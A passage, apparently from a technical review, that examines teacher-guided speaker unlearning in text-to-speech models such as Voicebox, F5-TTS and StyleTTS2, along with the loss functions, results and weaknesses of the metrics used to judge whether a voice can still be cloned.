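- $x_{ctx}^f$ is the forget speaker's real audio outside the gap.
- $z^f$ is the sequence of phoneme labels, which fits both $x^f$ and $\bar{x}$.
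- $m$ and $v_t$ are the mask and the predicted velocity, as in Voicebox's own loss, and $\theta^-$ now stands for the student's weights.
- $x_0$ is the noise mixed into the student's input. Kim and colleagues also write $x_0$ for the noise that gives the teacher its voice, called $\varepsilon$ here, and don't say whether the program draws the two separately.

The retain loss is Voicebox's original loss, with both the context and the target taken from one retained speaker's recording:

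$$\mathcal{L}_{retain} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| m \odot \big(x^r - (1-\sigma_{\min})\,x_0 - v_t(x_t^r,\, x_{ctx}^r,\, z^r;\, \theta^-)\big)\big\|^2.$$

Both are ordinary squared errors with a definite target, so the forget loss has a minimum that training can approach, unlike the reversed losses. The total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{retain} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{forget}, \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

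As printed, this formula gives the retain loss a weight of 0.2 and the forget loss a weight of 0.8. This is surprising because forget speakers supply only a fifth of the samples, so a plain average would give 0.2 to forgetting and 0.8 to retaining. The printed weights may be swapped. If they are correct, and the program averages the two groups separately, each forget sample counts sixteen times as much as each retain sample. Which weights are used could matter to anyone who repeats the experiment, because they change the balance between suppressing one voice and preserving the rest.

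In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the student for 145,000 updates, with 75 seconds of audio in each batch. The original model was trained for 500,000 updates. Their other Voicebox model, trained on LibriTTS, needed 10,000 further updates to unlearn ten speakers. *Demo Overview* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the page of audio samples for the method, puts this at around 2 per cent of the original training.

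TGU takes more computing time than its number of updates suggests, because the teacher has to generate speech for every forget sample. When Lee and colleagues applied TGU and SGU to F5-TTS, TGU took 430 hours on two graphics processors and SGU took 48. Generating the teacher's speech probably accounts for much of the difference.

### One recording, drawn three times

Suppose a forget speaker has recorded the line "I'm hoping for the best, said Harry", one of the sentences on the demonstration page. The recording lasts 2.4 seconds, or 240 frames. During training, the program draws it three times. The voices and gaps below are invented for illustration.

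| Draw | Forget speaker's audio that the student receives | Target for the gap | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frames 1–30 and 211–240 | The same words in a deep voice | A different voice can fill a gap in this person's speech |
| 2 | Frames 1–60 | The same words in a high, light voice | The different voice need not be deep |
| 3 | Frames 217–240 | The same words in a hoarse voice | This person's audio does not predict the voice at all |

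The phoneme labels are the same in all three draws, so the student can still predict the words and their timing, but the voice changes unpredictably. If the program then draws a retained speaker's recording, the target is that speaker's voice, and the student has to use the surrounding audio as before.

Conflicting targets might be expected to produce an average of the three voices, since the prediction that minimises squared error is an average. Flow matching avoids this. If the tiny constant $\sigma_{\min}$ is ignored and the student's noise is drawn independently, the best possible prediction is

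$$v_t^{*} = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{x} - x_0 \,\big|\, x_t^f,\, x_{ctx}^f,\, z^f\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{x} - x_0 \,\big|\, x_t^f,\, z^f\big].$$

The forget speaker's audio drops out of the second expression because the teacher made $\bar{x}$ without it. Given the labels, the clip adds no information about the target, so the student does best by ignoring it. The partly noisy spectrogram $x_t^f$ remains and prevents the blur. At the start it is pure noise, so any voice is possible and the predicted velocity is an average over all of them. As the noise clears, the spectrogram begins to resemble one voice more than the others, and the prediction averages only over voices that fit. Each starting noise therefore leads to a single voice. Given a forget speaker's clip, a perfectly trained student would produce the same range of voices as the original model does without a clip.

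The forget loss trains the student to ignore clips of the forget speakers, and the retain loss trains it to copy clips of everyone else, so both losses can be low only if the network distinguishes the two groups. TGU has no separate component for recognising speakers, so the network has to learn the distinction in its own weights. Kim and colleagues' training curves fit this account. Similarity to the forget speakers fell steeply within the first tenth of training, while similarity to retained speakers also fell but then recovered. The student may have first learned to ignore clips in general and only later to ignore just those of the forget speakers. A model that works this way might keep its ability to copy the forget speakers and merely stop using it.

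### How random the voices are

"Random" here means drawn from the voices that the original model tends to produce without a clip, which reflect its training data. For Voicebox, these would mostly sound like audiobook readers. The method does not check whether the teacher's voice resembles that of the forget speaker, who may well be in the training data. With about 7,000 readers in the data, such a match should be rare, and a developer could discard any target that scores high on similarity to the forget speaker.

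Kim and colleagues describe the replacement as "a random, untraceable voice", but the forget speaker's pace may survive. The TGU losses change only the network that fills in the spectrogram, so the separate network that sets phoneme lengths still follows the pace of the clip. A clip of a forget speaker who talks slowly could therefore still lead the model to produce slow speech in a stranger's voice. Pace alone would rarely identify anyone, but it is still information about the speaker.

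The random voices can also come from recordings. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues adapted the method to StyleTTS2, they gave the teacher a random retained speaker's clip instead of no clip. Their student learns to match a short voice vector, which has no frames to align.

### The method needs the person's recordings

The forget loss contains $x^f$, so a developer can't run TGU without audio of the person who wants to be forgotten. Kim and colleagues used about 15 minutes per speaker on average, after setting aside five minutes for testing, and each recording needed a transcript aligned with its frames. They did not vary the amount to find the minimum. The developer also needs the original model and recordings of retained speakers.

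If someone is in the training data, the company has to train on their recordings once more before deleting them. Someone outside the training data has to give the company recordings it never had, and may be reluctant to do so because they are trying to stop it from using their voice.

Kim and colleagues applied SGU and TGU to one speaker outside the training set, using recordings from LibriTTS, and the copies no longer resembled that person. Lee and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the two methods can't handle such speakers, but their objection that each new request requires more training is better supported. Kim and colleagues added in 2026 that existing methods assume all requests arrive at once, although people ask to be removed at different times, and that a later round of training can bring back a voice that an earlier one suppressed. A company that relied on TGU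 might therefore have to keep everyone's recordings for as long as new requests came in.

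## How do researchers measure whether a voice can still be copied?

To check whether unlearning has worked, researchers give the model clips of speakers it was meant to forget and speakers it was meant to retain, then score its output with software, because listening tests are slow and expensive. Nearly all the scores rely on speaker embeddings, so they share the weaknesses of the networks that compute those embeddings.

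### One score, two meanings

The scale of speaker similarity (SIM) depends on the network that computes the embeddings. Kim and colleagues used WavLM-TDCNN, on which recordings of different people average 0.09 and two recordings of the same person average 0.66. Lertpetchpun and colleagues used Microsoft's *wavlm base plus sv*, on which StyleTTS2's copies scored about 0.88 against the clips they imitated. When they gave StyleTTS2 a different speaker's clip to imitate, its output still scored about 0.63 against the original clip.

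A score of 0.65 therefore suggests a good copy on the first network and an unrelated voice on the second. Rescaling makes this plain. On WavLM-TDCNN, 0.65 lies 98 per cent of the way from different people to the same person. On the other network, it lies 8 per cent of the way from a substituted speaker to a copy:

$$\frac{0.65-0.09}{0.66-0.09}\approx 0.98, \qquad \frac{0.65-0.63}{0.88-0.63}=0.08.$$

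Strangers could score this high if all embeddings shared a large component. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a shared vector $c$ and a personal vector $d_s$, and the personal vectors all have the same length and are perpendicular to $c$ and to each other. The similarity between two strangers is then $\|c\|^2/(\|c\|^2+\|d_s\|^2)$. If $c$ accounts for 63 per cent of the squared length, strangers score 0.63 even though their personal vectors have zero similarity. Lertpetchpun and colleagues did not examine whether this happens in their network.

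Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, advise researchers to compare raw scores with scores for real recordings of the same speaker. It also helps to use several networks. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) compared 21 synthesized sentences per speaker with 15 real recordings and repeated the comparison with different networks. Kim and colleagues and Lertpetchpun and colleagues each used only one network. Lee and colleagues cite ECAPA-TDNN, a design that several networks share, so their SIM scores for F5-TTS may not be on the same scale as those for Voicebox.

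Even a network that is good at telling people apart may disagree with listeners about which voices sound alike. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, trained networks in 35 combinations of seven training objectives and five model set-ups. They compared the networks' scores with listeners' ratings of 16,905 pairs of recordings, each pair from two different people. Networks trained to classify speakers had rank correlations with the listeners of only 0.08 to 0.30, where 1 means both ranked the pairs in the same order. Networks trained to place a recording near the average of the same speaker's other recordings reached 0.40 to 0.50. Accuracy at telling speakers apart made almost no difference to agreement with listeners.

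Chen and colleagues link the disagreement to the number of directions over which a network spreads its speakers. Networks that used fewer directions agreed better with listeners. Cutting one network's embeddings from 192 numbers to three raised its correlation with listeners' judgments from 0.08 to 0.74, but networks with such short embeddings made far more mistakes about who was speaking. The best network for deciding whether two recordings come from the same person may therefore not be the best for judging how alike two people sound. After unlearning, an output can score like a stranger's voice and still sound rather like the forget speaker.

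### A low score can come from noise

Noise lowers the speaker similarity score (SIM) even when the speaker is the same. In a test of noise removal, Kim and colleagues covered half of each clean recording with noise ten times as powerful as the speech. SIM fell from 0.689 to 0.213, close to the range for different people, and word error rate (WER) rose from 4.3 to 47.9 per cent. A low SIM is therefore evidence of a changed voice only when WER is also low. The Voicebox model that produced near-noise when given forget speakers' clips had too high a WER to meet this condition.

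Smaller distortions can affect SIM while leaving the words clear. Carbonneau and colleagues divided each speaker's recordings into two groups and checked whether an embedding network could tell the groups apart. They used the equal error rate, which should be 50 per cent when both groups contain the same voice. For a large WavLM network, the rate was 50 per cent with untouched recordings, but it fell to 38 per cent when one group had faint white noise, 33 per cent when one group had longer recordings, and 32 per cent after a filter changed the balance of bass and treble. They recommend generating the same sentences as in the real recordings, checking noise levels and correcting the tonal balance. These effects could explain small differences in SIM between methods, but probably not a fall from 0.7 to below 0.2.

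### A score for randomness

SIM can't show whether the replacement voices vary, which is the aim of teacher-guided unlearning (TGU), since a model that always substituted the same stranger would also score low. Kim and colleagues therefore introduced speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting, or spk-ZRF. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give the unlearned model a clip and a sentence, and compute the embedding of its output.
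2. Give the original model the same sentence without a clip, so that it speaks in a random voice, and compute that embedding too.
3. Convert each embedding into a probability distribution with softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each entry and divides by the total.
4. Measure how far apart the two distributions are, average over all test sentences, and subtract the result from 1.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each distribution with the average of the two. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the distributions for sentence $i$, and $m_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_i+q_i)$, then

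$$\mathrm{JSD}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,m_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,m_i), \qquad \text{spk-ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{JSD}_i.$$

Kim and colleagues take a score near 1 to mean that the voices are almost as random as those the original model produces without a clip. A score near 0 would mean that the model follows a pattern. The score should be high for speakers the model was meant to forget, and it should match the original model's score for retained speakers.

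| Voicebox model | spk-ZRF, forget speakers | spk-ZRF, retained speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.846 | 0.857 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.846 | 0.823 |
| Fine-tuned on the others | 0.853 | 0.821 |
| Negative gradient | 0.842 | 0.840 |
| KL divergence | 0.810 | 0.838 |
| Sample-guided unlearning (SGU) | 0.866 | 0.860 |
| TGU | 0.871 | 0.857 |

The original model copies the forget speakers closely and has a spk-ZRF score of 0.846, while TGU, which replaces their voices, scores 0.871. Retraining lowered the score for retained speakers by 0.034, which is more than this difference of 0.025, yet it hardly changed how well the model copied them. The fine-tuned model still copies the forget speakers and scores 0.853. TGU scores highest, but a reader who saw only a score of 0.85 or 0.87 could not tell whether the model still cloned the voice.

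Scores from different models are not comparable either. Lee and colleagues report 0.925 for F5-TTS without any unlearning, tested on speakers from its training data. This is well above the score for TGU on Voicebox, so the usual interpretation would make F5-TTS the more random of the two.

The softmax step helps explain why the scores bunch together. This example uses three invented embeddings of four numbers each: $A = (0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$, $B = -A$ and $C = (0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$. Softmax turns every 0.5 into 0.366 and every −0.5 into 0.134, so $A$ becomes $(0.366, 0.366, 0.134, 0.134)$. The table gives the spk-ZRF for each pair, calculated with natural logarithms, first for these embeddings and then with all their numbers tripled.

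| Pair | Cosine similarity | spk-ZRF, length 1 | spk-ZRF, length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $A$ | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| $A$ and $C$ | 0 | 0.945 | 0.749 |
| $A$ and $B$ | −1 | 0.889 | 0.498 |

When embeddings are scaled to length 1, the full range of cosine similarity, from 1 to −1, shrinks to a range of 0.111. The range is even smaller for embeddings with more entries. For example, two opposite vectors with 256 entries of 1/16 or −1/16 score 0.998. Kim and colleagues' scores are much lower than that, so they probably did not scale their embeddings to length 1. If so, their scores also depend on the length of each embedding, unlike cosine similarity.

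A more serious problem is that a model that settles into one voice can score as well on spk-ZRF as one that produces random voices, even though Kim and colleagues designed the metric to detect models that settle into one voice. This problem does not appear in the published papers, but it follows from the formula. Suppose the original model, without a clip, produces voice $A$ half the time and voice $B$ the other half.

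- An unlearned model that also chooses between $A$ and $B$ at random matches the comparison voice half the time. It scores $(1+0.889)/2 \approx 0.945$.
- An unlearned model that always returns $A$ also matches half the time and scores 0.945.
- An unlearned model that always returns a voice midway between them has the embedding $(0,0,0,0)$, which softmax turns into four equal probabilities. It scores 0.971 against either voice, the highest of the three, with no randomness at all.

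A synthesizer may have no voice exactly at the midpoint, but the argument doesn't need one. Let $g(v)$ be the average score of voice $v$ against the original model's random voices. A model that varies its voice earns the average of $g$ over the voices it uses, and an average can't exceed the highest value. So there is always some single voice that would score at least as well. (This assumes that the two models start from separate random noise, which Kim and colleagues do not specify.)

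Researchers could test directly whether the voice varies by generating many sentences from one forget speaker's clips and comparing the outputs. The outputs should differ from one another as much as the original model's do when it receives no clip. Kim and colleagues plotted output embeddings for eight forget speakers, and after TGU the points for different speakers were mixed together. This suggests that the voice no longer depended on whose clip the model received, but the plot does not measure how much the voice varied.

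### Do the two groups separate?

Lertpetchpun and colleagues object that an average SIM is hard to interpret and doesn't show whether the scores for retained and forget speakers overlap. They add the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. In this case, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen output for a retained speaker resembles its clip more than a randomly chosen output for a forget speaker resembles its own. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means that every retained speaker's output scores higher than every forget speaker's.

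For example, suppose three outputs for retained speakers score 0.90, 0.86 and 0.80, and three for forget speakers score 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60. The retained speaker's score is higher in eight of the nine possible pairs with one output from each group, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching the similarity scale would not change the AUC, but using a network that ranked the outputs differently could.

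An AUC has to be compared with reference scores. Untouched StyleTTS2 scored between 0.46 and 0.59, because some people's voices are easier to copy than others. A perfect filter, which replaces every forget speaker's clip with a retained speaker's, scored between 0.87 and 0.93. It could not reach 1 because some substituted voices resembled the forget speaker more than some copies resembled the clips they were made from. A method can also score higher than the perfect filter by damaging the speech. With one forget speaker from the training data, one of Lertpetchpun and colleagues' methods scored 0.95 against the filter's 0.90, but its WER for that speaker was 7.9 per cent, compared with 2.6.

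AUC also doesn't measure the size of the gap between scores. If every retained speaker's copy scored 0.88 and every output for a forget speaker scored 0.80, the AUC would be a perfect 1, even though 0.80 is much closer to a copy's 0.88 than to a substituted speaker's 0.63.

### Resemblance to the other forget speakers

Suppose Anna and Beth both ask to be forgotten, and the model answers Anna's clips in Beth's voice. SIM and AUC compare the output only with Anna's clip, so they count this as a success. Lertpetchpun and colleagues introduced Forget Set Similarity (FSSIM) to detect such cases. Let $F$ be the set of forget speakers, $u_i$ an output generated from a clip of speaker $s_i$, $\phi(u_i)$ its embedding and $\bar e_s$ the average embedding of speaker $s$. The two versions are

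$$\text{Avg-FSSIM} = \mathbb{E}_{u_i}\left[\frac{1}{|F|-1}\sum_{s\in F\setminus\{s_i\}} \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(u_i),\bar e_s\big)\right],$$

$$\text{Max-FSSIM} = \mathbb{E}_{u_i}\left[\max_{s\in F\setminus\{s_i\}} \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(u_i),\bar e_s\big)\right].$$

The first metric measures how much an output resembles the other forget speakers on average, and the second measures how much it resembles the closest of them. Both leave out the speaker whose clip the model received, so neither measures how much the output resembles that speaker. Neither metric is defined when there is only one forget speaker.

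| StyleTTS2 system | Forget speakers | Similarity to own clip | Avg-FSSIM | Max-FSSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 15 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Perfect filter | 15 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Untouched | 100 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Perfect filter | 100 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested seven systems with 15 speakers from the training data, and all seven had a Max-FSSIM of 0.91. With 100 speakers, the scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.95. All of these scores exceed 0.86, the threshold above which they treat two recordings as coming from the same person. They conclude that the models still generate speech very similar to that of at least one speaker the models were meant to forget, and that "worst-case identity leakage" remains unresolved.

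Another possible explanation, supported by the perfect filter's result, is that this network rates almost any voice as similar to someone in a group of 15. The filter gives the model a retained speaker's clip to copy, so no forget speaker's voice can leak from the clip, yet its Max-FSSIM is the same as the untouched model's. The 0.91 is even higher than the 0.88 that copies score against their own clips, although using average embeddings probably raises it a little by smoothing out differences between recordings.

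Other results support this explanation. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues used the 0.86 threshold to detect clips of a single forget speaker, the average similarity for retained speakers fell from 0.87 to 0.63, so the filter must have replaced most of their clips too. The threshold comes from Microsoft's example code for the network, which includes a comment that the best value is "dataset-dependent". When Carbonneau and colleagues compared seven networks on 42 speakers, this network had the highest error rate at telling people apart, 5 per cent.

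Larger groups also produce more chance resemblances. If a random voice has a 5 per cent chance of passing for any particular person, its chance of passing for at least one of 14 others is $1-0.95^{14}$, or 51 per cent. For 99 others, it is over 99 per cent. A high maximum score is weak evidence of leakage unless it exceeds the maximum for voices of people outside the forget set, and in the 15- and 100-speaker experiments it hardly ever did. Leakage is still possible, because a score that starts at 0.91 has little room to rise. Repeating the test with a network that separates speakers better would help show whether leakage was absent or went undetected.

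### One convincing copy is enough

Max-FSSIM finds the closest forget speaker for each output and then averages over all outputs, so it does not measure the worst case. Like mean SIM, it hides rare failures. Suppose 98 per cent of a model's outputs score 0.15 against the forget speaker and 2 per cent score 0.66, as a real recording of that person would. The average is 0.16, which looks like success. But someone who generates 100 versions of a sentence has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one good copy, if the attempts are independent. Researchers could instead report the best score from 100 attempts alongside the best score from 100 unrelated voices, since the highest score rises with the number of samples even when the voices are unrelated.

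Averages also cover only the kinds of recordings researchers test. Kim and colleagues took their three-second clips from audiobooks, whereas a forger might have a voicemail or a shouted sentence from a video. The kind of recording can change the score even when the model is unaltered. Lee and colleagues found that unaltered F5-TTS scored 0.668 on audiobook speech and 0.217 on emotional speech by actors. The model may have copied the emotional voices badly, or the embedding network may have failed to match them. Researchers can't tell which without scores for pairs of real emotional recordings, and a low score after unlearning would be just as ambiguous.

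People who know a speaker may recognise habits that an embedding leaves out. Carbonneau and colleagues could predict a recording's pitch and voice quality fairly well from its embedding, but not its speaking rate or the length of its voiced sounds. So if a TGU model keeps the pace of the forget speaker's clip, SIM will barely reflect it. Carbonneau and colleagues propose a separate measure that compares how long a speaker holds different kinds of sounds. Two sets of recordings by one person differed by 2.15 on average, and recordings by two people with similar speaking rates differed by 18.4. Researchers could apply this measure to the output of an unlearned model.

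Carbonneau and colleagues also note that listeners who don't know a speaker find such habits hard to judge. The 25 people who rated voices for Kim and colleagues were general listeners comparing pairs of recordings. A mother who gets a call from someone imitating her child knows the real voice much better, which can make her harder to fool. But she may also recognise her child's rhythm in a voice that the software scores as a stranger's.

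## How well does teacher-guided unlearning work, and does it work in other models?

Teacher-guided unlearning (TGU) works well in Voicebox, the model for which Kim and colleagues designed it. When given clips of the ten people chosen for unlearning, the model produced speech that scored about as similar to their voices as a stranger's would, and it still copied other people almost as closely as before. Two other groups adapted the method to F5-TTS and StyleTTS2 and got much weaker results. The three experiments differ in so many ways that the cause is hard to isolate.

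### Ten forget speakers in Voicebox

Kim and colleagues used the same ten readers as in their retraining experiment, with about 20 minutes of audio each. They tested the model on recordings held back from the unlearning. They again measured retained performance with LibriSpeech readers, so those scores show whether the model can still copy people who are new to it.

| Voicebox model | SIM, forget speakers | WER, forget speakers (%) | SIM, retained speakers | WER, retained speakers (%) |
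|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 2.1 | 0.649 | 2.1 |
| Negative gradient | 0.402 | 5.0 | 0.437 | 6.1 |
| KL divergence | 0.179 | 47.2 | 0.408 | 5.2 |
| Sample-guided unlearning (SGU) | 0.194 | 2.5 | 0.523 | 2.6 |
| TGU | 0.169 | 2.4 | 0.631 | 2.5 |
| Real recordings | – | 2.5 | – | 2.2 |

Teacher-guided unlearning (TGU) lowered speaker similarity (SIM) for the forget speakers from 0.708 to 0.169, which is at the upper end of the usual range for two different people (0.02 to 0.17). This drop was about 87 per cent of the difference between the SIM of a copy and that of a stranger, compared with about 3 per cent for retraining without the ten readers. The word error rate (WER) stayed close to that of real recordings, so SIM fell because the voice changed, not because the output was noise.

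The retained speakers' score fell by 0.018, or 2.8 per cent. Part of this drop may be ordinary variation between training runs, since retraining from scratch lowered the score by 0.006.

All four columns are needed to compare the other methods. KL divergence came within 0.01 of TGU on similarity to the forget speakers, but only because its output was close to noise, and it also copied everyone else poorly. Negative gradient barely distinguished forget speakers from retained ones. SGU suppressed the forget speakers almost as well as TGU and kept the speech clear, but its score for retained speakers fell by 0.126, seven times as much as TGU's.

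In 2026, Kim and colleagues used scores for real recordings to set thresholds on this similarity scale. A method fails to preserve voice copying if its score for retained speakers is below 0.46, and fails to suppress it if its score for forgotten speakers is above 0.32. Negative gradient fails both tests, KL divergence fails the first, and SGU and TGU pass both.

TGU's result also depends on the strength of classifier-free guidance, $\alpha$, which anyone running the model can change from its usual 0.7. When Kim and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0, similarity to the forget speakers rose from 0.169 to 0.265, which is above the usual range for strangers, so the clip still had some influence on the voice. Turning guidance off would not help a forger much, because 0.265 is far below the score of a good copy. It also made copies of retained speakers worse, lowering their score from 0.631 to 0.552.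 Setting $\alpha$ to 0.3 and 1.0 gave forget scores of 0.198 and 0.187.

### Similar voices and other tasks

A model that ignores some people's clips and copies everyone else's could easily confuse people who sound alike. Kim and colleagues tested this with LibriSpeech clips that had a similarity above 0.40 to a clip of at least one forget speaker. When copying these people, the original model reached a similarity of 0.637 and the TGU model reached 0.622. This loss of 0.015 is no larger than TGU's loss for retained speakers in general. SGU fell to 0.411, a loss of 0.226, so it seems to have treated people who sounded like a forget speaker as forget speakers too.

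Across all the retained clips, resemblance to a forget speaker had a weak positive correlation (0.14) with how closely the TGU model copied the clip. If the model had often treated retained speakers as forget speakers, the correlation should have been strongly negative. But a resemblance score of 0.40 is moderate, since most pairs of recordings of one person score above 0.57. The test therefore provides little evidence about siblings or skilled impressionists.

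The network may also have learned to ignore clips based on background sounds such as hiss, as well as the speaker's voice. Kim and colleagues drew each reader's training and test clips at random from the same pool of audiobook recordings, which probably share a microphone and a room. To test whether background sound matters, researchers would need new recordings of the forget speakers made somewhere else.

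TGU slightly affected Voicebox's abilities beyond voice cloning. Voicebox can also repair a recording by regenerating a noisy stretch to match the speech around it. In the noise-removal test, similarity after the repair fell from 0.666 with the original model to 0.641 with the TGU model, and WER rose from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent.

Voicebox can also produce speech in varied voices without a clip, for example to make training data for speech recognisers. Kim and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Speech Distance, which compares the distribution of generated speech with that of real speech. Lower scores mean more natural and more varied output. Two halves of a real collection scored 164.4 against each other, the original model scored 170.2 and the TGU model scored 177.8. The TGU model's gap from real speech was thus 13.4, more than double the original's 5.8. Kim and colleagues attribute the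 larger gap to the forgotten speakers, but ten readers out of 7,000 seem too few to narrow the range of voices so much. Another possible cause is that a fifth of the student's training examples had synthetic speech as their target.

### What listeners heard

The 25 listeners were aged 20 to 45 and had a high level of English. They rated how similar each output was to its clip, from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("very similar"). They also compared the quality of each output with the original model's, from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better).

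| Source of speech | Similarity, forget speakers | Similarity, retained speakers | Quality, forget speakers | Quality, retained speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.44 | 4.47 | 0 | 0 |
| SGU | 1.45 | 3.12 | −0.53 | −0.15 |
| TGU | 1.28 | 4.67 | −0.45 | −0.02 |
| Real recordings | 3.89 | 3.70 | +0.22 | +1.00 |

Listeners rated the speech that the TGU model generated from forget speakers' clips close to the bottom of the similarity scale, which matches the embedding network's results. For retained speakers, they heard no loss of similarity and almost no loss of quality.

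However, the ratings measure more than the voice. Real recordings of the same person scored lower than the original model's copies, probably because listeners were also told to consider speaking style, acoustic conditions and background noise. A copy reproduces the room acoustics and hiss of its clip, which a second real recording may not share. A random voice doesn't reproduce them either, so the fall from 4.44 to 1.28 probably reflects a change in room acoustics as well as a change of speaker.

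Speech quality for forget speakers fell by 0.45, about halfway from "no difference" to "slightly worse". The drop may come from the training targets, since little in the student's training pushed it to produce better speech than the teacher's synthetic samples. Slightly worse speech in a stranger's voice does little harm to the person who asked to be forgotten. It matters more to a retained speaker whom the model wrongly treats as a forget speaker.

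### One, three or ten speakers

Kim and colleagues also ran both methods with smaller groups of forget speakers.

| Method | Forget speakers | SIM, forget speakers | SIM, retained speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGU | 1 | 0.173 | 0.586 |
| SGU | 3 | 0.209 | 0.566 |
| SGU | 10 | 0.194 | 0.523 |
| TGU | 1 | 0.164 | 0.624 |
| TGU | 3 | 0.159 | 0.626 |
| TGU | 10 | 0.169 | 0.631 |

SGU did more damage to retained speakers as the group grew, while TGU's scores hardly changed. WER stayed between 2.3 and 2.9 per cent throughout. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that TGU scales well, but the ten-speaker model had 145,000 training updates, while the models with one and three speakers apparently had only 10,000. Since similarity for retained speakers falls early in training and then recovers, the longer run may have hidden harm from adding speakers. Ten speakers is also a small number for a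 commercial service.

The short run shows that 10,000 updates are enough to suppress one speaker. Kim and colleagues reported in 2026 that this took 29 hours on two A100 graphics processors. Their TGU scores for a single speaker match those from 2025 to the last digit, so both sets probably come from the same trained model, not an independent repeat. But SGU's retained score was 0.586 in 2025 and 0.479 in 2026. The speaker or the settings may have changed, but a gap of 0.107 is a reason not to rely on single runs.

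The closest thing to a repeat of the TGU experiment is the run on LibriTTS, where Kim and colleagues also used 10,000 updates. Similarity to the forget speakers fell from 0.503 to 0.184, and retained similarity fell from 0.610 to 0.548. WER rose by only 0.1 points in both groups. The suppression was about as complete as before, but the retained speakers lost 10 per cent of their score, compared with 3 per cent in the main experiment. The shorter training can't fully explain the difference, because the single-speaker run was just as short and cost only 4 per cent. A model that has learned from less speech may have a less secure ability to copy voices, so that any further training disturbs it more. (Kim and colleagues give the number of forget speakers in this repeat as one in their main text and ten in their appendix. The one probably belongs to their test on an unseen speaker.)

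### F5-TTS: weaker suppression and more damage

F5-TTS fills gaps in audio by flow matching, as Voicebox does, so the method seems easy to transfer to it. Lee and colleagues adapted SGU and TGU to F5-TTS, using the code that Kim and colleagues had released. The forget speakers were the ten from Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, and LibriSpeech readers again represented the retained speakers.

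| F5-TTS model | SIM, forget speakers | WER, forget speakers (%) | SIM, retained speakers | WER, retained speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.657 | 3.36 | 0.678 | 1.95 |
| SGU | 0.106 | 3.70 | 0.290 | 2.12 |
| TGU | 0.510 | 4.03 | 0.549 | 2.21 |

After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, TGU had lowered similarity to the ten forget speakers by 0.147, to 0.510, and similarity to the retained speakers by 0.129. The model had become slightly worse at copying everyone, with little sign that TGU had singled out the people it was supposed to suppress. The similarity scale may differ from the one Kim and colleagues used, so the 0.510 may not be directly comparable with scores for Voicebox. SGU scored 0.106 on the same scale, and if that is taken as the score for an unrelated voice, TGU went about 27 per cent of the way from a copy to an unrelated voice.

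SGU reached that low score, but the model lost most of its usefulness. Its retained score was only 0.290, which means it copied every voice poorly. SGU still separated the two groups better than TGU did, with a gap of 0.184 against 0.039, but the groups come from different collections, so a small gap in their scores means little.

Fine-tuning on the retained speakers alone lowered the score by 0.024, so ordinary further training accounts for only a small part of TGU's 0.129 drop. The other 0.105 seems to come from the unlearning.

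Lee and colleagues designed a competing method that changes the model's internal signals while it generates speech. Their method scored 0.477 on the same forget speakers, so even in their own comparison TGU was not far behind on suppression. TGU's larger disadvantages were its training time and the harm to retained speakers.

### StyleTTS2: three ways to replace a voice vector

Trachu, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2026) adapted TGU to StyleTTS2 in *Targeted Speaker Poisoning Framework in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*. The paper is another version of the study by Lertpetchpun and colleagues that introduced the area under the curve (AUC) to this problem. It has a different title and lists the first two authors in reverse order.

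Trachu and colleagues trained only the diffusion model that generates StyleTTS2's voice vector. They froze everything else to avoid harming other abilities, such as pronunciation, and trained each version for 60,000 updates.

In the teacher-guided version, a frozen copy of the diffusion model, the teacher, always receives a retained speaker's clip and produces a vector. The student receives the same clip half the time and a forget speaker's clip the other half. Training reduces the squared difference between the two vectors, so the student learns to produce a random retained speaker's vector when given a forget speaker's clip.

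The encoder-guided version follows the same steps but takes its target vector from the style encoder, which computes it directly from the retained speaker's real recording. Trachu and colleagues expected this to be a cleaner signal, because the teacher's vector contains whatever errors the teacher makes.

To either version they could add a triplet loss, which applies only when the student receives a forget speaker's clip:

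$$\mathcal{L}_{triplet} = \max\big(\|x-a\|^2 - \|x-n\|^2 + \beta,\; 0\big), \qquad \beta = 0.3.$$

Here $x$ is the student's vector, $a$ is the target, which is the retained speaker's vector, and $n$ is a forget speaker's vector. Suppose the squared distance from $x$ is 0.4 to the target and 0.5 to the forget speaker. The loss is then $0.4-0.5+0.3=0.2$, and training pushes $x$ towards the target and away from the forget speaker. Once the squared distance to the forget speaker is at least 0.3 greater than the squared distance to the target, the loss is zero and no longer moves $x$.

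The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 means no separation between the two groups and 1 means complete separation. It includes the perfect filter for comparison.

| StyleTTS2 system | 1 forget speaker | 15 forget speakers | 100 forget speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
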